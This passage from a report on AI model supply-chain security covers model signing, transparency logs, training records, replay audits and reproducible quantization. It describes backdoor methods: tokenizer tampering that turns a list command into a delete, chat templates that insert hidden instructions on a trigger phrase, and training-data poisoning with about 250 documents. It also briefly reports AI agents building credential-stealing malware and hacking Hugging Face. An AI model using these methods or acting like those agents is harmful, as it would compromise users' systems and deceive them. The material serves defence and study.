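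The tree also makes it easy to prove that an entry is in the log. For entry 3, the proof is three hashes: the hash of entry 4, the combined hash of entries 1 and 2, and the combined hash of entries 5 to 8. The user's software hashes entry 3, combines the result with these three in order and checks that the final hash matches the root. Doubling the log adds only one hash to the proof, so a log with a billion entries needs about 30. The publisher can put the proof next to the model, and users can check it offline without downloading the log.

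The operator can show with a similarly short proof that today's tree contains all of yesterday's entries unchanged. A dishonest operator could still keep two trees and show each to different people, which security engineers call a split view. Independent observers can catch this by comparing the roots they have received.

If users insist on a log proof, a publisher that signs a special version of a model for one customer must leave a public entry for it in Sigstore's log. The log does not stop the publisher from signing that version, and it prevents split views only if observers compare roots. Google (2025) therefore claimed slightly too much when it wrote that Sigstore makes split views impossible, so that every user "would get the exact same model".

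A log entry does not show whether a signature came from the publisher or from a thief using the publisher's account. If a thief signs a poisoned model, the user's check still passes, because the files match the manifest, the signature is valid, the account name is correct and the entry is in the log. Only the publisher can know that it did not sign the model. The publisher therefore has to watch the log, preferably with a program that raises an alarm whenever a new entry appears under its name. This does not protect anyone who loads the poisoned model before the publisher reacts.

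The idea came from website security. In 2011 intruders broke into DigiNotar, a company that issued website certificates. The attack led to Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that website owners can search for certificates they never requested. Medicine packaging had no such logs. Burroughs Wellcome could print a distinctive seal, but it had no list of every seal made in its name.

### A worked example

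A model with 7 billion 16-bit (2-byte) weights takes up about 14 gigabytes. Meiklejohn and colleagues hashed and signed a repository of almost exactly that size, for Google's Gemma 2B. On a server with 128 virtual processors, hashing took 0.88 seconds and the whole signing process took 1.36 seconds.

That is about 16 gigabytes per second, faster than most people could manage, and the server could keep the whole repository in memory. When a model was too big for the server's memory, the speed fell to about 1.6 gigabytes per second. At that speed, 14 gigabytes would take 9 seconds. A home computer that reads its disk at 500 megabytes per second would need 28 seconds. Verifying the signature itself adds about 6 milliseconds.

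Suppose the release contains the first four files in the table below, and an attacker has tampered with the copy a user downloads. The hashes are made up and shortened to their first four characters.

| File | Purpose | Hash in the manifest | Hash of the user's copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| model.safetensors | Weights | 3fa1 | 3fa1 |
| config.json | Structure of the model | 5d20 | 5d20 |
| tokenizer_config.json | Text settings, including the chat template | c86e | c86e |
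| tokenizer.json | Vocabulary | 91c4 | e07b |
| chat_template.jinja | A second chat template | Not listed | 7a9e |

The attacker has altered tokenizer.json, so its hash no longer matches the one in the manifest. The check fails even though all 14 gigabytes of weights are intact. The attacker could put the new hash in the manifest, but then the publisher's signature would no longer match it.

The attacker has also added chat_template.jinja, a file that loading software commonly looks for by name. If this were the only change, every file in the manifest would still match, so the result would depend on how the checking program treats files that the manifest does not list. A strict program rejects them, but Sigstore's *Releases*, the change log for the signing tool, describes an option to ignore unsigned files. With that option on, the check would pass, and the software might then load the attacker's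 template.

The option exists because download tools leave harmless files behind. IBM's instructions are safer because they name the items to skip, which are the housekeeping files of the version-control program Git. An attacker could then alter those files, but could not add a template, without failing the check.

### The files around the weights

Two groups of researchers showed in 2026 how much an attacker can do without changing the weights. Both attacks use files that look like ordinary settings.

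A model produces a sequence of numbers, and the tokenizer's vocabulary turns each number into a piece of text. In *Tokenizer Tampering*, a HiddenLayer report, Divyanshu (2026) changed one entry in that vocabulary. The model picked the same number, but different text came out. In one demonstration, a harmless command to list files turned into a command to delete one. In others, the altered vocabulary sent web requests through an attacker's server, or added an instruction that leaked passwords whenever the model used an outside tool.

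Divyanshu warns that later training does not rebuild the vocabulary, so every model derived from a tampered one inherits the change. He recommends checking the entire model package with signatures or something similar.

The other attack uses the chat template, a small program that arranges a conversation into the format the model expects. It runs before every reply, and the user doesn't normally see its output. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Hofman and colleagues (2026) added fewer than ten lines to the templates of 18 models. When a chosen phrase appeared in the user's message, the new lines inserted hidden instructions, and the models' average accuracy on factual questions fell from 90 to 15 percent. Answers to other messages did not get measurably worse. The altered files passed all of Hugging Face's automated security scans. *BadTemplate* (2026) describes a similar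 attack that also needs no training.

Fogel and colleagues report that, as of April 2026, about 180,000 repositories on Hugging Face held GGUF files, but these files contained only 3,130 distinct templates. That number is small enough for a hub to review them all and flag any new one, which would be a useful addition to signing.

The file format determines whether a signature on the weights file also covers the template. GGUF stores the template in the same file as the weights, so one hash covers both. Other common formats store it in a separate file, so a publisher who signs only the weights leaves the template unprotected.

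*Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (Arif, Lou and Zheng, 2026) examined this gap with another attack, which combined altered settings with a "wrapper", a script that prepares the prompt and edits the answer. Without a defence, the attack visibly changed 91 to 100 percent of outputs on five recent models. Signing the model but not the wrapper and settings reduced this to 75 to 82 percent. The hidden code still ran, and the researchers attribute the variation to how software displays, reads and filters the output.

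They argue that a signature over the full package blocks the attack by design, which holds unless the attacker is the publisher.

The manifest should also cover configuration files and program code, since a configuration file can point to code. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the security company JFrog found a fake Llama model whose configuration directed the loading software to the attacker's code. If the user had allowed the software to trust code from the repository, the attacker's code ran before any weights were read.

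### Would a signature have exposed the known attacks?

The fake Llama model came from a newly opened account. An AI agent had built it to steal passwords and keys, then tested it on its own machine and leaked its own secrets. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories involved on the day they appeared, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim. A signature would not have revealed the malware, because the account's owner could have signed the files. A user who required Meta's signature on anything named Llama would have rejected the fake, but also every honest adaptation of Llama by someone else.

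The same problem arises with a campaign described in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026). On 26 November 2026, Düzgün scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious GGUF models, which had been downloaded 2,428 times in total. The title overstates the harm, since Hugging Face counts downloads rather than people, and not everyone who downloads a model runs it.

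In two of the five models, the attacker had hidden a program for controlling Windows computers. It was stored after the weights, where loading software does not read. Days after uploading the models, the attacker changed their chat templates so that they would output requests for users to run a command that unpacked and started the program. Someone who had kept the manifest of the first version could have seen that the file had changed. But publishers often update models, and the attacker could have signed both versions.

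Signing could have helped more with the 1,681 leaked Hugging Face access tokens. If the real publisher signs with a separate key or account, a thief's upload has no valid signature and fails the check. If the hub automatically signs each upload in the name of whoever is logged in, the thief's upload may also get a valid signature, and the publisher could then discover it only by watching the log. Automatic signing is much more convenient, but it can leave the signature protected only by the hub password.

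Signing works best against a break-in at the hub itself, provided the publisher keeps the signing key or account elsewhere. AI agents hacked Hugging Face in 2026 (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*).

Lookalike names exploit users' uncertainty about who published a model. In October 2026, *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, 2026) reported on fake copies of the Qwen2 model that used their victims' computers to mine cryptocurrency. One of the most popular copies contained no neural network. A program that accepts any valid signature would accept an impostor's. The OMS tool guards against this mistake by making users of the Sigstore method state whose signature they expect. They still have to get the name from a reliable source, because the check will pass if they copy it from the fake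 model's page.

CoSAI cites the SolarWinds attack as an example of stolen signing keys, but that attack involved tampering during the build. DigiNotar is a better precedent, because intruders there could obtain valid certificates for websites they did not own. A short-lived key is less likely to be stolen, and a log helps a publisher discover a theft, but a user who checks only the signature cannot tell that the key was stolen.

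### Who signs models

Hugging Face has long let publishers use their own keys to sign commits, which are changes to a repository. In 2023, Jiang and colleagues found signed commits in 132 of 63,182 repositories, about 0.2 percent. Meiklejohn and colleagues cite that study and another from 2024, and state more cautiously that fewer than 2 percent of models used the feature.

Other software hubs had mixed results with signing. Maven Central, which distributes Java packages, requires a PGP signature on each one. PyPI, the Python equivalent, made PGP signatures optional. Few publishers used them, users could not verify many of the signatures that existed, and PyPI eventually dropped the feature. The FDA required manufacturers to seal medicines, and PyPI's experience suggests that an optional signature that takes extra work will not spread far. PyPI later returned to signing, and *Tampered Tokenizers*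 (Holmes, 2026) lists it with Maven Central and the software installer Homebrew among the services that have adopted Sigstore-type signing.

NVIDIA has gone furthest in signing models. Since March 2025 it has signed every model it publishes in its catalogue, NGC, and marked each one with a "Signed" badge. Its signature on a version of Meta's Llama 3.1, for example, shows that the files are the ones NVIDIA released, but not that they match what Meta released. An intruder who controlled the web page could display the badge next to any file, so users should check the signature themselves.

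Google tested automatic signing on its own hub, Kaggle. According to OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025), publishers uploaded models as usual, and the hub signed each one with the uploader's Kaggle identity, logged the signature and displayed the result. The case study describes Kaggle in one place as having integrated OMS and in others as an experiment with a prototype, so Kaggle is weaker evidence of adoption than NVIDIA's catalogue.

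IBM's signed Granite models show that a publisher can sign its models without waiting for a hub. But signing was still uncommon across the wider market in 2026. Fogel and colleagues found that open models had no equivalent of the build records that protect mature software, and in May Holmes said the remaining problem was inconsistent adoption rather than missing technology.

Hugging Face, the largest hub, may now be able to change that. NVIDIA agreed in September 2026 to buy it for $12.9 billion (Huang, 2026, *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*). NVIDIA signs everything it publishes in its own catalogue, and it would then own a site with more than 3 million models, most of them from other people. Signing those would be a different task, because the hub would have to establish who each publisher is.

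### Is signing premature or too costly?

Meiklejohn and colleagues set out the main objection to their proposal, which is that open models have more urgent problems, the tools and the market are still changing too quickly, and any workable solution would cost too much.

Their measurements largely settle the point about computing time. Recording a signature added about half a second, whatever the size of the model. Hashing a 1-terabyte file took 13 minutes, which added 19 percent to the 69 minutes spent saving it. Each user who checks a model must repeat the hashing, but not the signing.

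The measurements don't include people's time. Someone has to decide who may sign, tell users which identity to expect, watch the log and investigate anything unexpected. Signing may cost more in administration than in computing, much as the FDA expected new labels to cost more than sealing machines. Automatic signing at the hub would remove much of that work for small publishers, but it would rely on the hub's login.

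Meiklejohn and colleagues answer the objection that signing is premature by arguing that hubs can adopt it first, without waiting for the many programs that train and run models to stabilize. The case for waiting has weakened since then. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues announced a stable version of the signing tool in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (2025), and NVIDIA has been signing its catalogue for more than a year and a half. The tool also treats a model as a folder of files, so a new model format does not require a new kind of signature.

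The objection that other problems are more urgent is stronger. The malicious models found in late 2026 mostly came from attackers who published under their own accounts or under lookalike names, and a signature by itself stops neither. Attackers also have little reason to forge or steal a signature while users accept unsigned models, the same gap that unsealed capsules left. Signing therefore gives the first publishers limited protection. The benefit grows as more publishers sign, because software can then reject unsigned models without also rejecting most legitimate ones.

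## Record the training data and the training run

A valid signature does not rule out tampering before signing, such as a planted document in the training data or an insider's change to the training code. Finding that kind of tampering requires a record of how the developer made the model.

Drug makers keep such a record for every batch of medicine. The part of the federal regulations that requires tamper-evident packages also requires manufacturers to record which lots of ingredients went into a batch, which equipment they used, and who carried out and checked each significant step. Buyers never see this record, but it matters when a product is faulty inside an intact seal. It would not have helped in the Tylenol case, because the capsules left the factory in good order.

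### How little poison it takes

The 250 malicious documents that Banerjee and Aarne mention come from a joint study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. Half of the models read about 20 tokens per weight, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. The other half were all of the two smallest sizes and read either half or twice that amount. The team scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the clean text and trained three models for each combination.

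The poisoned documents trained the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and to write normally otherwise. The team measured the effect by perplexity, which is higher for less probable text. A rise of 50 after the trigger meant the text had noticeably broken down. With 250 documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size, but with 100 documents the attack failed.

The largest model learned the backdoor just as well as the smallest, even though it was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text and the poison made up only 0.00016 percent of its training tokens. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to poison. If the attack depends on the number of documents instead, larger datasets make it easier, because there are more places to plant the same 250 documents. The team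 found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the shorter training that follows, where raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack.

Gibberish was convenient because the team could measure it during training, but it is a crude goal for an attacker. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complicated behaviour needs more documents. They also did not test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a side experiment, a backdoor that switched the model's language from English to German slowly weakened as training continued on clean text.

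Two studies from 2026 disagree about what later training does to a backdoor. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned only the first stage of training, then used clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor survived, worked more often in larger models (up to 4 billion weights) and left scores on ordinary tests unchanged. Their main experiments used about 100 million poisoned tokens, more than 200 times as many as 250 documents contain, but the largest model still sometimes misbehaved with 1/200 of that amount.

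*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) reports the opposite trend. Its poison made models favour one named thing over another. Fine-tuning left about 40 percent of the effect in a model with 65 million weights, but under 15 percent in models with 709 million and 1.3 billion. The trends may differ because a general preference shows up in everyday answers, where later training can correct it, while a dormant backdoor does not. A developer therefore can't count on later training to remove poison.

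### Why checking a sample fails

Suppose that 250 of the 100 million documents in a dataset are bad, and that reviewers read 10,000 documents chosen at random. The chance that they come across at least one bad document is

1 − (1 − 250/100,000,000)^10,000 ≈ 2.5%

They would have to read about 277,000 documents for an even chance and about 1.2 million for a 95 percent chance. At a minute each, 1.2 million documents would take one person about ten working years. If the dataset grew to a billion documents and the attacker still planted 250, the original sample of 10,000 would have a 0.25 percent chance of including one.

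The reviewers would also have to recognise a bad document. Gibberish is easy to spot, but many of the documents that Hu and colleagues planted read like ordinary technical writing. A filtering program can scan the whole dataset, but it catches only what its designers thought to look for. Banerjee and Aarne therefore recommend combining filters with auditable records of what data the developer used and where it came from. With these records, investigators can go back to the data once they know what to look for.

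### What different records prove

Developers can document training in several ways, listed here from weakest to strongest.

| Record | What it proves | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Model card | Nothing beyond what the developer chose to write | Whatever the developer chooses |
| AI bill of materials | Nothing by itself; if signed, who supplied the list | Names of datasets, earlier models and software |
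| Signed build record | That a particular computer system reported making this file from these inputs | The inputs and the steps |
| Dataset commitment | That an item is or is not in the set the developer committed to | Nothing about the other items |
| Replayable transcript | That the replayed steps lead from one saved version to the next | Data, code and intermediate weights, at least to the auditor |
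| Zero-knowledge proof of training | That the developer calculated every proved step correctly from the committed data | Almost nothing about the data or weights |

A model card is a description that the developer publishes with the model. Meiklejohn and colleagues point out that nothing stops a publisher from lying in one, and that the cards are often vague about training data. Writing a card takes only time, and a developer can write one for a model of any size.

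An AI bill of materials lists a model's ingredients more systematically, in a format that software can search. The idea comes from conventional software, where such lists help companies find products that contain a faulty component. The Google paper *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain* (Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024) argues that the list should include datasets because a model depends on them much as a program depends on its libraries. The developer still writes the list and can leave something out.

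### Signed build records

A signed build record also covers how the developer made the model. The SLSA framework, whose map of attack points appears earlier, specifies what the record should contain for software, and Chaudhuri and colleagues want to extend the approach to models. The system that runs the training automatically records the hashes of the code, data and any starting model, a description of the process, and the hash of the finished model, then signs the record.

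Before training, developers usually remove duplicates from their data, fill in missing fields, relabel examples and add text written by other models. Each operation produces a new dataset and gives someone a chance to interfere. Chaudhuri and colleagues therefore want the record to include the data's lineage, meaning every change between collection and training. A hash of the final dataset alone would not show where a bad document came in.

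Signing the record doesn't guarantee that it is true. An intruder who controls the training system, as the SolarWinds attackers controlled the build platform, could use it to sign a false one.

The record is small, so the size of the model is not an obstacle. Hashing the data takes the most computation. Most of the effort goes into getting every team that handles the data to use systems that keep the record.

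### Proving that a document was or was not used

Developers often refuse to publish their training data because it is commercially valuable or legally sensitive. A dataset commitment lets them answer questions about single items without revealing the rest. Meiklejohn and colleagues build such a commitment from a Merkle tree, the structure that also protects Sigstore's log.

The developer uses a secret key to calculate a random-looking position in the tree for each document, stores a disguised hash of the document there, and publishes the tree's root. If someone later asks about a particular document, the developer proves which position it would occupy, then proves either that its hash is there or that the position is empty. Neither answer reveals anything about the other documents.

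Building a commitment to 100 million entries took 96 seconds, and proving or checking a single answer took tens of microseconds. The test ran out of memory beyond that size, but Meiklejohn and colleagues expect that storing the tree on disk would allow billions of entries. They measured lists of entries and did not train a model.

An absence proof covers only the exact item queried. If the attacker changed one comma in the planted document, the altered copy has a different position, and the developer could truthfully prove that the original was absent. More seriously, a dishonest developer can commit to a clean dataset and train on another one. Meiklejohn and colleagues acknowledge that the proofs are of little use until someone has shown that the commitment matches the data used in training.

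### Replaying the training run

One way to show this is to repeat part of the training. Under a 2023 proposal by Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, the developer gives an auditor a transcript of the run that includes the dataset, the settings and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. The auditor loads one checkpoint, trains on the data that the transcript lists next and compares the result with the following checkpoint. If the developer secretly used other data in between, the two should differ.

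An honest replay usually differs too, because computers round numbers. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. Working from left to right, it gets 1.004, rounds to 1.00, adds 0.004 and rounds to 1.00 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and the total rounds to 1.01. A graphics processor (GPU) splits long sums into thousands of parts and combines them in an order that depends on the hardware, so two types of GPU can give slightly different answers. Over many training steps, the differences build up.

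Random choices during training, such as the order of the data, also have to match. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) notes that careful settings can make training repeatable on one type of machine with one software version. Exact repetition is generally not guaranteed on a different type of GPU or after a software update. An outside auditor may have neither the developer's hardware nor its old software.

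The simplest remedy is for the auditor to accept a replay that ends within some tolerance of the next checkpoint. Frequent checkpoints allow a tighter tolerance, because each replay starts again from the developer's weights and rounding errors have less time to grow. But a tolerance also gives an attacker room to hide small changes. *Hawkeye* (2026) warns that a malicious provider might exploit this, and that nobody has shown such tolerances to be safe against a deliberate attack.

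Other methods are designed to produce an exact match. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) has the developer save rounding decisions so that the auditor can round the same way. In one of the paper's comparisons, training took 11 seconds and the audit took 13.5. *Hawkeye* reproduces the arithmetic of particular NVIDIA GPUs bit for bit on an ordinary processor, so the developer's training run doesn't have to change. It covers only matrix multiplication, the main operation in training.

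The largest demonstration of exactly reproducible training is Open-1B, a language model with 1.61 billion weights. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (*OPEN-1B*, 2026) fixed the order of every sum and of the data, and the source of every random number, so that different kinds of machine produce identical results. They published the dataset, the code and a checkpoint every 100 steps of the 80,957-step training run. Anyone can replay a step on a home computer and check that the result matches exactly.

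This made training about five times as expensive as with standard software. The run took 29.5 days on 48 GPUs. At the speed the team measured, one of those GPUs would need about a day to replay 100 steps and more than two years to replay the whole run, so the team wants many volunteers to check different parts of it.

Replaying only part of the run can be enough to detect tampering if the tampering is spread out. If the developer had secretly added 250 documents at random points in the run, an auditor who replayed 10 of the roughly 810 stretches between checkpoints would have about a 95 percent chance of replaying at least one of them. If all 250 were in one stretch, the chance would be about 1 percent. An attacker might well concentrate them, since Souly and colleagues planted their language-switching backdoor in a half-trained model within a few hundred steps.

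The whole run yields one hash, which identifies the run. Donaghy and colleagues write that this hash proves how they trained the model, but the proof comes from people replaying the steps. They work for Gensyn, which made the replay software, and they describe the software's core library as proprietary, so an independent version of that library would make the audits more convincing. Still, Open-1B shows that an exact audit is possible for a real, though small, language model. The method suits developers who are willing to publish everything, and most leading developers are not.

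### Proofs that keep the data secret

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that they did a calculation correctly without revealing the numbers that went into it. For training, the developer commits to the data and starting weights, expresses each training step as a set of equations and proves that the hidden numbers satisfy them. Checking a proof usually takes well under a second, but producing one takes much more computation.

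Kaizen, a 2024 system, took about 15 minutes to prove one training step of an image classifier with about 10 million weights. At that rate, proving a run with as many steps as Open-1B's would take more than two years, even though the classifier has less than a hundredth of Open-1B's weights. Another system, zkDL, proves a step for networks of the classifier's size in tens of seconds, according to *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025).

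Fine-tuning with adapters takes much less computation to prove because it changes only a small set of added weights. In *zkLoRA*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved such steps for models with up to 13 billion weights. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports 17 to 31 seconds of proving per step, or two to four days for 10,000 steps, and a final proof of about 4 megabytes. These systems take the original model as given, so they would not detect a backdoor from its first training.

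In *zkLLMPoT*, a newer system from Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), the developer commits to a finished model, an auditor then picks test questions, and the developer proves how the model scored on them. The system doesn't prove how the model was trained, although its name suggests a proof of training for large language models. Proving the main calculations took 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion weights. The method is fast because it skips the training, which Liang and colleagues consider too computationally demanding to prove for models of this kind. An auditor who doesn't know a backdoor's trigger is unlikely to include it in the test questions.

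A proof of a large model's full training would show that the developer used the committed data, but outsiders still could not search that data for poison, because it would stay secret. Replay exposes the data to inspection and currently takes less computation. If a developer can't publish its data, a practical compromise is to let a trusted auditor, such as a regulator, do the replay in private.

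### Insiders

Most protections against poisoning assume an attacker who has to sneak material in from outside, but an employee with access to the training system doesn't need to. Meiklejohn and colleagues cite only one real case of a compromised training run, for which ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, dismissed an intern in 2024. There may be others, since companies have little reason to publicise them.

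A build record helps against insiders only if they cannot write it themselves. SLSA's strictest build level requires the build system to keep its signing key out of reach of its users and their programs. An employee who started a training run with altered code could not then hide the change, because the record would contain the hash of the code that ran. Someone would still have to compare that hash with the hash of the code that colleagues had reviewed.

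The record is less useful when the insider's job is to change the data. A labeler can mislabel some examples on purpose, and Souly and colleagues note that attackers could infiltrate the outside contractors who often supply fine-tuning data. The bad labels would appear in the record as normal work. The record could at least show who supplied them, as a batch record shows who weighed an ingredient, which helps an investigation and may deter some people.

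A record that the company keeps is little use if its management orders the tampering. Only a check that outsiders can carry out, such as replaying the training run, could then contradict the company's account.

### Tracing a bad dataset

Even a complete and accurate record does not show that a model is safe. If a developer unknowingly downloads 250 poisoned documents, the bill of materials will list the dataset, the commitment will include the documents and every replayed step will match. Donaghy and colleagues rightly limit their claim about detecting backdoors to those that rely on undisclosed data.

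The record helps after someone discovers poisoned data by other means. In 2021 programmers found a serious flaw in Log4j, a widely used software component. Chaudhuri and colleagues recall that it sat as many as twelve layers deep in other products, so companies struggled to work out which of their systems contained it. Datasets spread similarly, because developers reuse them and build new models on old ones. With searchable records, a developer could list every model that used a bad dataset, including any built from those models.

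Banerjee and Aarne report that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator revealed a backdoor in the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, after placing malicious text in public code repositories that were used to train it. Other developers may have collected the same text. Customers can't tell which models are affected unless developers keep records and will answer questions about them. A dataset commitment would let a developer prove that its data did not include the known copies of the text, without publishing anything else.

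If the bad documents were in the training data, a record of the data's order shows when the model was first trained on them. A developer could then remove the documents and resume training from the last suitable checkpoint before that point. This would cost less than starting again, but all training done after the checkpoint would be lost.

A match shows which models to test first. It doesn't prove that a model has a backdoor, since Souly and colleagues found that 100 documents had no effect where 250 did. The search ends at the first developer in the chain who kept no record.

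## Keep the record intact when a model is converted or adapted

The record of a model's origins often ends when someone other than the developer quantizes it, fine-tunes it or merges its weights with another model's. Each of these steps produces new files that the developer's signature does not cover. Repackagers create a similar gap in the medicine trade. They buy drugs in the manufacturer's containers and sell them in different ones. They have to break the manufacturer's seal to do this, so the seal can't show the final buyer whether the medicine is still the original. Drug tracing laws therefore require a record that connects the new package to the old one.

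### How the law follows a repackaged medicine

In the US, the Drug Supply Chain Security Act of 2013 requires each package of prescription medicine to carry an identifier, printed as a barcode. Under the U.S. Code's *§ 360eee–1*, a repackager may accept a drug only if the seller supplies records of the drug's earlier sales. The repackager must put its own identifier on each new package and keep records linking it to the manufacturer's identifier for at least six years. If a pharmacy or wholesaler asks whether the identifier on a package is genuine, the repackager normally has to answer within 24 hours. Each owner keeps its own records, and in an investigation officials can gather them to trace each sale back to the manufacturer.

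The EU relies on shared databases instead. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2016/161* (2016), which fills in the details of the Falsified Medicines Directive, requires a seal and a barcode with a serial number that a forger has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of guessing. A repackager who replaces them must first check that the seal is intact and that the database lists the old number as active, then cancel the old number and apply a new one. The pharmacist checks the seal and the new number, and cancels that number when handing over the medicine. A number copied from an empty box therefore no longer works.

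The EU rule requires repackagers to inspect the old seal before destroying it. Anyone who converts a model should likewise check the developer's signature before starting, because users can't check that signature against the converted files.

Both laws were mostly but not fully in force in late 2026. The US requirement to trace individual packages electronically took effect in November 2023, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *A Refill on Relief* (2026), but the FDA gave companies more time. It first exempted small pharmacies until November 2026, as Healthcare Purchasing News' *FDA Grants Exemptions to Small Pharmacies from Drug Distribution Security Requirements* (2024) reported, and has since extended the exemption by a year. The FDA's *Exemptions under the Drug Supply Chain Security Act* defines a small pharmacy as one whose owner has 25 or fewer full-time pharmacists and technicians.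 Larger companies that can't comply have to request a waiver. The pharmacists' association NCPA's *Pharmacies speak up on DSCSA* (2026) says exempt pharmacies must still buy from authorized suppliers, have access to the sales records and investigate suspect products.

The EU rules have applied since February 2019, mainly to prescription medicines. Italy and Greece had until February 2025 to comply. Italy got the delay because it already had its own system of tracking stamps, according to Portolano Cavallo's *Anti-counterfeiting of medicines* (2025). Queirós's *EMVO and EMVS Update* counts 31 countries and more than 145,000 connected users in the verification system, which Italy joined in 2026. Italy's transitional period runs until February 2027, and Startmag's *Why digital healthcare is not taking off* reports that four of the nine measures needed to implement the rules were still missing.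 The EU has just published a rewrite of its medicines legislation, which may change the legal basis for these rules (Quotidiano Sanità's *Farmaci. L'Europa cambia le regole* (2026)).

False alarms have been a problem for the European system. Queirós gives an alert rate of 0.08 percent for December 2025, down 56 percent from January 2023, and still lists reducing false alerts as a goal. A check on converted models would have the same problem on a larger scale if honest conversions often failed it.

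The records kept under these laws show where the tablets supposedly came from and whom to ask if they turn out to be wrong, but the records do not prove that the repackager put the right tablets in the new box. Anyone with the same inputs can check a converted model more directly by repeating the conversion and comparing the two files, which is called re-derivation.

### Why an honest repeat can produce a different file

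GGUF's most popular formats store weights in small blocks. For each block, the software picks a scale and replaces every weight with a small whole number, called a code. Multiplying the code by the scale gives back roughly the original weight. This made-up block has only four weights:

| Original weight | Code if the scale is 0.070 | Code if the scale is 0.068 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 2 | 2 |
| −0.31 | −4 | −5 |
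| 0.47 | 7 | 7 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 1 |

A tiny difference in the scale has changed the second code. The software searches for the scale that loses the least accuracy, and when two candidates are nearly tied, a rounding difference can change which one it picks.

The rounding depends partly on the compiler, the program that turns the quantizer's source code into instructions a processor can run. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and calculates 1.23 × 1.45 − 1.78. If it rounds after multiplying, 1.7835 becomes 1.78 and the answer is 0. If it does both operations in one step and rounds only at the end, the answer is 0.0035. Many processors have an instruction for the combined step, and some compilers use it by default.

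Liu and Tsai measured the effect with llama.cpp, the program that most GGUF converters use. They quantized a model with 1.5 billion weights on an Apple computer with an ARM processor and on a Linux computer with an x86 processor, the type in most PCs. Each machine produced the same file every time it ran, but the two machines' files matched for only one of four quantized formats, the one that involves no search for the best scale.

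When they told the compiler not to combine the two operations, all four formats matched. They tested the change's effect on quality with only one model and one format. Perplexity went from 10.744 to 10.750, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. A proposal to make this setting the default in llama.cpp was still open in September 2026.

### What 198 popular repositories disclosed

Liu and Tsai started with the 200 most downloaded repositories in the GGUF format and dropped two that turned out to contain no GGUF weights, leaving 198. For each one, they checked whether an outsider could find the full-precision weights, the version of the quantizing software, the calibration data, and details of the build environment, such as the compiler, its settings and the type of processor.

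None of the 198 repositories disclosed all four. For 148, the weights and calibration data were available, or at least the weights of the model that the publisher named as the starting point. Nineteen model cards named the llama.cpp version, but none of the repositories recorded the full build environment, and GGUF has no field for it. The search covered both the cards' text and the files' metadata. Liu and Tsai also had AI agents try to disprove the verdict for 12 cards, and none succeeded.

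The score of 0 out of 198 measures disclosure. A patient outsider may still be able to reproduce the files by guessing the missing settings and checking whether the result matches. Liu and Tsai tried this for four of the repositories, all from one publisher who discloses more than most. They tested two files from each, one with roughly 4 bits per weight and one with 8.

Using only what the model cards disclosed, they reproduced one of the eight files. They then added two missing details:

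- **The full recipe.** A label such as "Q4_K_M" suggests one standard recipe, but the publisher had stored some groups of weights more precisely than the standard recipe does. The exact choices were in the published file's header, though not on the card.
- **The compiler's rounding setting.** This mattered on the ARM machine. On the x86 machine, the default already kept the two operations separate.

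With both details, seven of the eight files matched exactly on the x86 machine and five on the ARM machine. Two of the three ARM failures were harmless, since the files differed only in how they stored blocks of zeros. The third file failed on both machines. Its publisher had used an older llama.cpp version that adapts its calculations to the processor it is built on, and Liu and Tsai tried six configurations without reproducing the file.

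The trial shows that the obstacle to reproducibility is often a few lines of missing information, which a publisher could add with almost no effort. But it covered only four repositories, all from an unusually open publisher, so it can't show how many of the other 194 are reproducible.

#### Calibration data

Some quantizers first run the model on sample text to measure which weights matter most, then preserve those weights more accurately. They save these measurements in a calibration file, which llama.cpp users call an importance matrix. In the trial, Liu and Tsai used the calibration files that the publisher supplied.

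They also tried to recreate one of these files from the same model and the same sample text. All 186 entries covered the right number of tokens, but none of their values matched the original file exactly. The typical difference was only about 5 parts in 100,000, yet quantizing with the recreated file changed 141 of the model's 335 groups of weights. The converter therefore has to publish the calibration file itself and its hash, not just the sample text.

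### Linking the converted file to the original

A converter's own signature proves who published a quantized file, but not that the file is a faithful conversion of the developer's model, because it does not cover the calculation in between. Liu and Tsai therefore propose that the converter sign a manifest of everything that went into the conversion, so that anyone can repeat it. For a GGUF file, it would contain:

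| Entry | What the converter records |
|---|---|
| Source | Hash of the full-precision weights |
| Recipe | Storage format of every group of weights |
| Calibration | Hash of the exact calibration file |
| Build | llama.cpp version, processor type and compiler settings |
| Other contents | Tokenizer, chat template and metadata |
| Result | Hash of the quantized weights |

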